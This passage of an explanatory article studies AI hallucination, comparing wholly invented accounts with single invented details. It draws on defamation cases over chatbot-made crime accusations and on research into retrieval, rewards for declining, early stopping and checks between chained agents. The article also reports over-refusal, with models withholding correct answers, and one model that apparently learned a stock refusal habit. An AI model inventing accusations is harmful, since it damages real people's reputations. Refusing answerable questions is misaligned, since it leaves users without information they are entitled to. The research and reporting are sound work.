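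A better test would put the same false claim, such as a conviction for fraud, into two biographies of one little-known person. One biography would be otherwise true, and the other would add an invented trial, victims and a prison term. If more readers of the second biography believed the person had been convicted, that would be direct evidence that an invented account is more dangerous than an invented detail that makes the same main claim.

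### True details around an invented crime

Defenders of the ranking can also point out that invented accounts get the most important facts wrong, such as who a person is, whether something exists or whether someone committed a crime. The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian private citizen, is the clearest example of the last error.

Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. According to a complaint filed for him by the Vienna privacy organisation noyb (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill the third. In the reply, the boys had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, the case had shocked the nation, and Holmen was serving the maximum sentence of 21 years. None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime.

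The invented murders are the story's central claim, and the trial, sentence and national shock all depend on them. But Holmen really is from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb describes the age gap between the two boys in the story as eerily similar to the real one. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, it is unclear how the true and false details came to be mixed. Some of the true details could be lucky guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities.

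The true details probably make the story more dangerous for Holmen. If ChatGPT had placed the crime in Oslo and given him two daughters, more of the text would have been false and its factual precision lower, but neighbours who read it would have had reason to think it was about another man. A text with more false claims can therefore do less harm, which is a problem for any ranking based on how much of a text is false.

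The complaint describes Holmen as deeply troubled and warns of harm if the text were to spread in his home town, a fear that seems reasonable. It does not report that anyone else believed the story, so the harm on record is his own distress. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT to which it had since added web search, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirms that ChatGPT no longer calls him a murderer.

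Noyb asked Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025. Noyb's case page lists the complaint as pending, so no authority has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate. Noyb's first complaint about hallucination, in April 2024, concerned only a wrong date of birth for a public figure. An invented detail can therefore be challenged as inaccurate under the same law as an invented murder, though the possible consequences are very different.

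The Cummins text has the same structure as the story about Holmen, but someone is unlikely to lose his friends or his job over a false claim that he played rugby for Great Britain. The story about Holmen is so serious because of the murder accusation, and a model can generate an accusation in a few words.

### Lawsuits over false accusations

Such accusations have led to several lawsuits in the United States. In June 2026 the law professor Eugene Volokh, who keeps track of them, distinguished three kinds in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*:

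- Thoroughgoing hallucination, in which the model makes up the accusation.
- Merged namesakes, in which it combines documents about two people with similar names, as alleged in *Battle v. Microsoft*.
- Overstatement, in which it summarises a real document but exaggerates the accusations in it.

The first kind often involves an invented account, and the third is closer to an invented detail. But Volokh classifies the lawsuits by the source of the falsehood, not the structure of the text, and he doesn't rank the three kinds by harm.

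#### An embezzlement claim that one reader checked

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. According to Walters's *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, ChatGPT named him as the defendant in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist. If so, the summary was an invented account, because its claims about the dispute depended on a case that nobody had brought.

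A Georgia court ruled in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. As Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, explains, it rejected the claim for three separate reasons:

1. The output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read its warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's information. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.
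2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The judge held that knowing a system can make mistakes does not make its publisher negligent. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", roughly that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and he had not done so.
3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

The ABA Journal reports that Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge answered that OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them.

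This is the best-documented case of an invented accusation, and it apparently did no lasting harm. According to a law firm's overview on Mondaq, Riehl never repeated the claim to the public. But Riehl was an unusually well-placed reader, since he sat on the foundation's board and knew how ChatGPT could go wrong. The case shows that an invented account can be harmless when the reader knows enough to doubt it, but not what would have happened if a prospective employer had asked about Walters.

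#### Accusations that may have reached many people

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck claims that Google's AI accused him of many crimes, including sexual assault, the abuse of a minor and a shooting. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) identifies the product as Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the case, but she did not decide whether Google is liable.

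Some of the alleged outputs seem to belong to one invented account. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) lists claims that Starbuck had stalked and harassed a nonexistent ex-wife, that this led to restraining orders, and that a court convicted him of violating one. Others, such as his supposed part in the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, can stand alone as false claims. Either kind could damage a reputation. Google does not contend that any of the outputs are true.

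Starbuck says the false statements reached his children and colleagues, and that at least two people asked him whether they were true. He also relies on a figure from Google's AI itself, which supposedly reported that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constantly making things up.

Adams allowed the figure at this stage because Delaware law only requires an alleged fact to be conceivable, a lower standard than the "plausible" one in US federal courts. The figure is very weak evidence of harm unless Google's records confirm it, because chatbots often produce precise figures without any data, and this one could be invented.

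Adams also explained why the Walters ruling did not decide this case. The Georgia judge had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, which had not yet happened in Delaware, and Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Adams left the effect of Google's warnings for later because the court did not know which users had seen which warnings. Results from Nahar and colleagues may be relevant, since they suggest a general warning helps some readers but leaves many errors unrecognised.

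#### Harm in daily life, as alleged

The most detailed description of harm comes from *Murray v. Alphabet*, which moved to federal court in May 2026. A Utah man alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, invented accusations that he had committed sex crimes. According to the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, strangers confronted him in shops and petrol stations, and his partner's family questioned him about the accusations. His house cleaners, it says, stopped coming after their mother heard the accusations, and she told others in town that he was a sex offender. He also says he lost clients and contracts and may go bankrupt.

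No court has tested these claims in the proceedings described there. If they are accurate, they are evidence that readers act on false accusations from an AI system, even when the accused person tries to explain. He says many people either wouldn't let him respond or didn't believe him. The claims would not show that the invention had to be elaborate to have this effect, because the label "sex offender" seems to have spread through the town without the rest of the story.

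#### One false phrase in a mostly accurate summary

The lawsuits that prompted Volokh's classification show how serious an invented detail can be. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A federal court ruled against him on the registration claim but held that the fraud allegations were still in dispute. He then settled without admitting or denying the accusations.

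Grybniak is suing Google and X over AI output that said a federal court had ruled that he committed securities fraud. In Volokh's reading of a sample from Grok, X's chatbot, the SEC does seem to have said he committed fraud, but the words "and a federal court ruling" seem to be incorrect. An editor could fix the sentence by deleting those words, but they turn an accusation into a judgment. A reader who checked the SEC's press release would find real fraud allegations that seem to confirm the story. An employer might well be more likely to believe this story than the one about Holmen, since no newspaper has ever reported on Holmen's supposed trial.

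Courts outside the United States have also considered such claims. In June 2026 a German court reportedly held that Google can be directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, and Google planned to appeal. The source is weak, because Utah Independent's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors* reprints a report by the Russian outlet RT.

The lawsuits suggest that a false accusation can do harm whether it is a whole invented account or a single invented detail, and that the harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. They can't show which form does more harm on average, because people sue over accusations of crime and dishonesty, and harmless invented accounts, such as an imaginary rugby career, never reach a court.

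### When other people rely on the text

The last argument for the ranking is that an error in a central claim spreads to whatever people build on it. Nahar and colleagues mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a court document that cited a nonexistent precedent. A legal argument that relies on that precedent fails, however careful the rest of the reasoning is.

A false detail can have the same effect if someone relies on it. Shao gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot misled a customer about the airline's fares for bereaved travellers. The airline, the fares and the customer's journey were all real, but one piece of wrong advice was enough to cause a legal dispute. Likewise, a lawyer who cites a real case but gets its outcome backwards may lose the argument, as may one who cites an invented case.

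An invented account may even be noticed sooner than a single invented detail. The opposing lawyer will look for the nonexistent precedent and not find it. A programmer who tries to install `dotenv-vault-lite` will get an error, unless somebody has since registered a package under that name. If the programmer instead installs a real package but gives it a wrong setting, the program may run for months before anyone notices.

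Errors can also spread without anyone deciding to rely on them. Shao warns that false text from AI systems may end up in later systems' training data, and noyb points out that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default. An invented account could do more damage than a single invented detail because it adds many consistent false statements, so the same story may appear in the training data in several forms. This is only a possibility, and neither Shao nor noyb measures how often it happens.

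### Grading usefulness and harm separately

The ranking holds up best as a judgment about whether a text answers the question. An invented account is a critical failure in that sense, because correcting it leaves the reader with little or nothing of what they asked for. It is not always a critical failure in terms of harm, and some invented details are. A grader can record the two things separately, as in these examples:

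| Text | Kind of failure | Left after correction | Likely harm if someone believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins's rugby career | Invented account | His name and occupation | Small |
| Holmen's murders | Invented account | His nationality, home town and number of sons | Severe |
| Perry's fraternity | Invented detail | Nearly the whole biography | Small |
| A patient's vomiting | Invented detail | Nearly the whole summary | Possibly severe |
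| The fraud ruling against Grybniak | Invented detail | Nearly the whole answer | Possibly severe |

The last column is a judgment that depends on the reader. A false rugby career, for example, could matter to a club about to hire Cummins.

It is sensible to fail a whole text for a false central claim when the text's use is unknown, as in most benchmarks. If the use is known, the most harmful false claim should decide the grade for harm, even if it isn't central. A hospital that chose between two systems only by the number of invented accounts could end up with the one that more often gets a patient's symptoms wrong.

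## How invented accounts are prevented

A model can avoid inventing a whole account by deciding once, before writing, either to find out who or what the subject is or to decline. To avoid inventing single details, it has to judge every claim. A measure that works well against one failure can therefore do little against the other.

### Asking whether the subject exists

The easiest precaution is to ask a model whether something exists before asking for a description of it. In Jung and Gonen's tests, asking about existence roughly halved the rate at which small models accepted invented things, but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro when the invention was a name. Asking first also helps only against invented accounts, because a model can correctly confirm that Matthew Perry exists and still get his fraternity wrong.

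A wrong "yes" could make matters worse in the same conversation, because later claims have to agree with it. Even a correct "yes" would not have prevented the Cummins text, since a real rugby player has that name.

### What retrieval does when it finds nothing, or the wrong person

In retrieval, a program turns the request into a search and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt, so the model can write its answer from them instead of relying only on its training. If the passages are about the right subject, they can prevent both whole invented narratives and single invented details, because they establish who the subject is and supply the details.

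The benefit of retrieval varies in practice. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the group that built SAFE) gave two small models short factual questions from four collections, with and without retrieved passages. Retrieval cut Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. Llama 3.1 8B gave more right answers with retrieval (37.7% against 32.1%), but also slightly more wrong ones (54.1% against 53.1%), because it declined less often.

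When a subject doesn't exist, the best search result is an empty one, since consumer chatbots often abstain when a search finds nothing. Instead of relying on the model to abstain, an operator can use a program that blocks a request for a biography when no passage is about the person. But searches rarely return nothing. A search for the invented "Battle for Wagner" would probably return pages about real battles, which could give a model better material for an invented account.

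*Sufficient Context* (2024), a study of models that are now old, found that retrieved text can make a model much less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, although GPT-4o's hardly changed. Some of that drop is an improvement, because the text sometimes contained the answer. But all the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the text lacked the answer. A survey, *SoK* (2026), cites hallucination rates of up to 33% for legal research tools that use retrieval, and attributes them partly to passages that are relevant to the topic but lack the necessary fact.

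A search can also return documents about a namesake. *AmbigDocs* (2024) tests models on documents about several things that share a name. It describes the worst outcome as arguably a merged answer, which mixes facts about these things without stating which is which. The merged biographies that Chiang and Lee studied, such as Dick Hanley's, came from retrieved passages, so retrieval can itself cause this kind of invented account.

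A program could reduce the risk by sorting the passages by person, using details such as birth year and profession, before passing them to the model. If it is unclear whom the user means, the program can ask. When one person is far better known than the others, *AmbigDocs* suggests that answering about that person can be more useful than declining to answer. Sorting won't help if the only page is about someone else with the same name, so the answer should always identify the person it describes.

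### Training a model to decline

Kalai and colleagues argued that models guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Wei and colleagues change the score during training:

$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if the model declines}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose it answers a question about Cummins's clubs twice, declining once (which scores 0) and inventing a club once (which scores −1). The average is −0.5, so training reinforces declining. If declining also scored −1, the two answers would tie and the model would learn nothing from them. If one answer is right (which scores 1) and the other declines, the average is 0.5, so training discourages declining. The model should therefore learn to decline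 mainly on questions it hardly ever gets right.

The table below gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four collections. The last column covers everything other than right and wrong answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Without retrieval, after training | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieval, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
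| With retrieval, after training | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Comparing the model with a version that got no credit for declining gives an estimate of how many right answers it withholds. With retrieval, that version answered almost every question and was right 52.2% of the time and wrong 47.7% of the time. The model with the three-way reward thus gave about 8 percentage points fewer right answers and about 29 points fewer wrong ones.

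The more points a model earns for declining, the surer it should be before it answers. By the same reasoning as Kalai and colleagues' calculation, a model that earns *a* points for declining should answer only if its chance *p* of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2.

Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a*. These results are for one collection, with retrieval:

| Points for declining | Answer only if *p* is above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
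|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that raising the reward for not answering from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points but right answers by 6.1, so the model lost far more right answers for each wrong one it avoided. The paper also found that the size of the reward controls this trade-off, and that moderate rewards work best in larger models.

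A cruder method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it never gets right in 256 attempts. This can make the model decline questions it could otherwise answer. One model trained this way declined 91.3% of a set of mathematics problems, and its share of right answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined only 2.7% of the same problems.

All of these tests use questions with short answers, and most concern real things. Results for the open model Apertus bear more directly on invented accounts. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version declined 87.1% of questions about invented names, up from 27.0% for its predecessor. It declined only 38.2% of questions about another set of nonexistent names, made by mixing real ones, up from 18.5%. On short questions about real things, the new version was no better. Both versions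 answered more than eight in ten of these questions and got roughly six or seven in ten wrong. A developer can therefore greatly reduce how many invented accounts a model starts while barely affecting its invented details.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers a possible reason. It distinguishes errors that draw on a model's knowledge of the subject from errors unconnected with it. A Llama model declined 82% of new cases of the unconnected type after training on examples of them, but only 33% of new cases after training on errors that drew on knowledge. Unconnected errors produce similar activations, so the model can learn a common pattern, whereas the activations for the other type vary from subject to subject. The clubs in the Cummins text are probably unconnected errors, while Perry's fraternity probably draws on real knowledge about him and his family.

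A model can decline more often without detecting gaps in its knowledge. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that LLaDA2.0-mini accepted 39.25% of nonexistent things as real, compared with 80.20% for Ling-mini-2.0. But about 70% of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals used one of two stock phrases, so it may have learned a stronger habit of refusing.

### Training for long answers

A long text needs a different reward because it usually contains both true and false claims. Rewarding factual precision alone does not work well, because a model can score highly by giving fewer details or by writing accurate text that doesn't answer the question (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 2025).

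*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with an all-or-nothing reward. A second model compares the whole response with passages from the web. The response gets one point if it contradicts none of them and zero otherwise. A response that admits ignorance also gets the point, because it contradicts nothing. The method also penalises the trained model for moving too far from its original behaviour, to stop it from exploiting the reward with very short answers.

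After this training, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims fell by about three quarters. Training with a graded factuality score also reduced false claims, but made the model worse at general chat. Its win rate on one test fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the all-or-nothing reward, it was 53.9%.

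On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined 55.2% of the time when the instructions allowed it. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the published figures imply that right answers fell from about 20.4% to 18.0%. When the model had to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, so only about one in 20 of the answers it withheld would have been right.

These results are good evidence that the reward prevents invented details, but it may not prevent wholly invented accounts. Web pages seldom contradict the biography of someone who never lived, so such a biography could earn the full point. Chen and colleagues also discarded training requests for which they found fewer than three documents, which probably removed most requests about nonexistent things. They did not test the model on invented subjects.

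The benefit may also depend on the training setup. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tried the same reward with different training requests. Qwen3-8B's score for biographies, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, barely rose, from 39.90 to 40.05, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 48.18 to 55.66.

One method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it answers. A program checks the training examples against web search results. The model then writes its answer from the reliable steps only. This raised Qwen3-8B's score for biographies to 49.73.

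Declining to answer at all did much worse in their tests, lowering Qwen3-8B's average score across five sets of requests from 65.6 to 30.2. This is a reason not to discard a whole biography because of a few doubtful details. It is not evidence against declining when the subject is unknown, because any response without supported claims scores zero. A refusal to write about a nonexistent person would therefore score the same as an invented biography.

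Another option is to make doubtful claims less specific, as *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes. A model that is unsure of an actor's birth date could give only the decade. This can preserve more information than deleting the claim, and *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) notes that it can work better in long texts. It can fix invented details, but not a wholly invented narrative. If the Cummins text mentioned "several Super League clubs" instead of Wigan and Warrington, it would still describe a career he never had.

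### Stopping before the false claims begin

The Llama 2 biographies that Spataru and colleagues studied usually stated true claims first, so ending them sooner made them more accurate. The model is history now, but the results show what early stopping can and can't do:

| When LLaMa2-70B stops | Claims per text | Factual precision | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the normal length limit | 43.9 | 44.6% | All |
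| At the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% |
| When an end marker is among the 5 likeliest tokens | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| When an end marker is among the 10 likeliest tokens | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| When inconsistency rises by more than 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 58.4% |
| When inconsistency rises by more than 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 34.7% |

Nobody can stop at the true drift point in practice, because finding it requires knowing in advance which claims are true. Stopping there serves as an upper limit for the other rules, but it still removes 58% of the true claims along with 92% of the false ones.

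The practical rules can be applied without knowing the correct answers. Two of them end the text as soon as the model ranks the end-of-text marker fairly high. The others compare each sentence with three more biographies of the same person and end the text when a sentence agrees with those biographies much less than the first sentence did.

Spataru and colleagues also had the model write five versions of every sentence and keep the one most consistent with its other biographies. Without early stopping, this raised precision to 53.3% and barely shortened the texts, but it took tens of times as much computation.

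Letting the model consult an outside question-answering tool while it wrote did not help in most settings. With one call, precision was 43.9%, slightly below the baseline. With unlimited calls it reached 54.4%, but the texts were much shorter, and early stopping gave precision about 10 points higher at a similar length. The model made unnecessary calls, couldn't handle the tool's mistakes, and sometimes began a new paragraph about the calls. It had only one example in the prompt to learn tool use from, so this is weak evidence about newer models properly trained to use tools.

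In 20 of the 500 biographies, every claim was false. Early stopping cannot improve the precision of such texts, which is zero wherever they end.

The consistency rules may also miss invented accounts because they measure how much inconsistency has risen since the first sentence. In an invented account, the first sentence may already be inconsistent with the model's other biographies, so inconsistency may never rise enough to stop the text. To prevent such accounts, a rule would need to check the first sentence by itself and make the model decline if it is too inconsistent. Probes that flag invented names during writing could serve the same purpose, though with the errors described earlier.

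### Checks between models in a chain

In some systems, several models work in sequence, and each treats the previous one's output as fact. For *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built such a chain to write financial reports. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, and a Writer turns them into prose. A Reviewer then checks the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. To test the chain, they altered 346 of the Researcher's figures across 140 questions, for example changing dollar amounts by 15–40%.

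In one illustration, the Researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an increase of 8.3%, the Writer attributes it to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the report. The altered figure is at first a single invented detail about a real company. Once the Writer adds an explanation, it supports a small invented account, because the supposed increase and its explanation both depend on it.

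GPT-4o, working without sources, caught 72.0% of the errors when it checked the Researcher's output but only 50.9% when it checked the final report. Adding a program that compared figures with the correct ones helped, but the two checks together still missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final report. Singh and Pawar count these as having escaped entirely, though some may be figures that later models left out.

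In a separate experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles, they compared three arrangements:

| Where the check takes place | False figures that survive | Reports with no false figure | Consistency score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| At the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| Between all stages | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Checking between stages reduced the share of false figures that survived by 42.2 percentage points compared with running the same tool at the end. The first check caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all three checks together caught 76.9%.

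Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the tool, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The check at the end could flag an error but not correct it, so it had little chance of keeping errors out of the report. A system that sent a flagged report back for revision might do much better. The checks also compared figures with known correct values, which real systems often lack. Without such values, five models caught between 51.4% and 87.0% of the altered figures in the Researcher's output.

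Their advice to put the first check first is sensible, but that check may not be enough by itself. After it, 70.2% of the false figures still appeared in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the chain without checks. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second check, so an error can be caught and still remain in the text.

In 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught, the next model dropped the false figure but did not use the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar think this explains the lower consistency score. A smooth report scores well even when its figures are false, so the score makes the checks look more harmful than they are. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct figure.

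The experiment tests protection only against invented details, since all the companies were real. If the first model had invented a company, a check on figures would have had nothing to compare them with. To prevent invented accounts, a system should first check that the subject exists and that the input is what it is labeled as. In the messaging system that Wu described, checking that the saved "summaries" were not server errors could have prevented the story about a platform crisis. Such a check is especially useful in systems that search repeatedly because, as *SoK* warns, a false claim in one step can influence what the system looks for in the next.

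### Withholding answers and inventing them

All of these measures can make a model withhold something true. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the small models that abstained most often also tended to abstain more on common things, and some abstentions contained false claims. Counting refusals is therefore not enough to judge a model. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tests for wrongly withheld answers with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, some of them about invented concepts.

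Tests with equal numbers of answerable questions and questions about nonexistent things are good for comparing models, but they can make refusals look more accurate than they would be in normal use. Suppose a model declines 87% of questions about nonexistent things and 5% of questions it could have answered correctly. In a test with 100 of each, it would decline 92 questions, and 87 of those refusals (95%) would be right. Now suppose that only 100 out of 10,000 requests concern nonexistent things and that the model could answer all the others correctly. It would still prevent 87 invented accounts, but it would also withhold 495 correct answers, so only 15% of its refusals would be right.

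Withholding nearly six answers to prevent one invented account could be reasonable for accusations of crime, where one invention can ruin a reputation, but it would be excessive for sports trivia.

A system that searches before declining can answer more questions. For Llama 3.1 8B after training, retrieval reduced the share of questions declined from 48.5% to 36.8%, and wrong answers fell slightly. A system can also decline only part of a request. Asked about Steve Cummins, it could confirm that a rugby player of that name exists, list the clubs it finds in a reliable source, and leave out the rest of his career.
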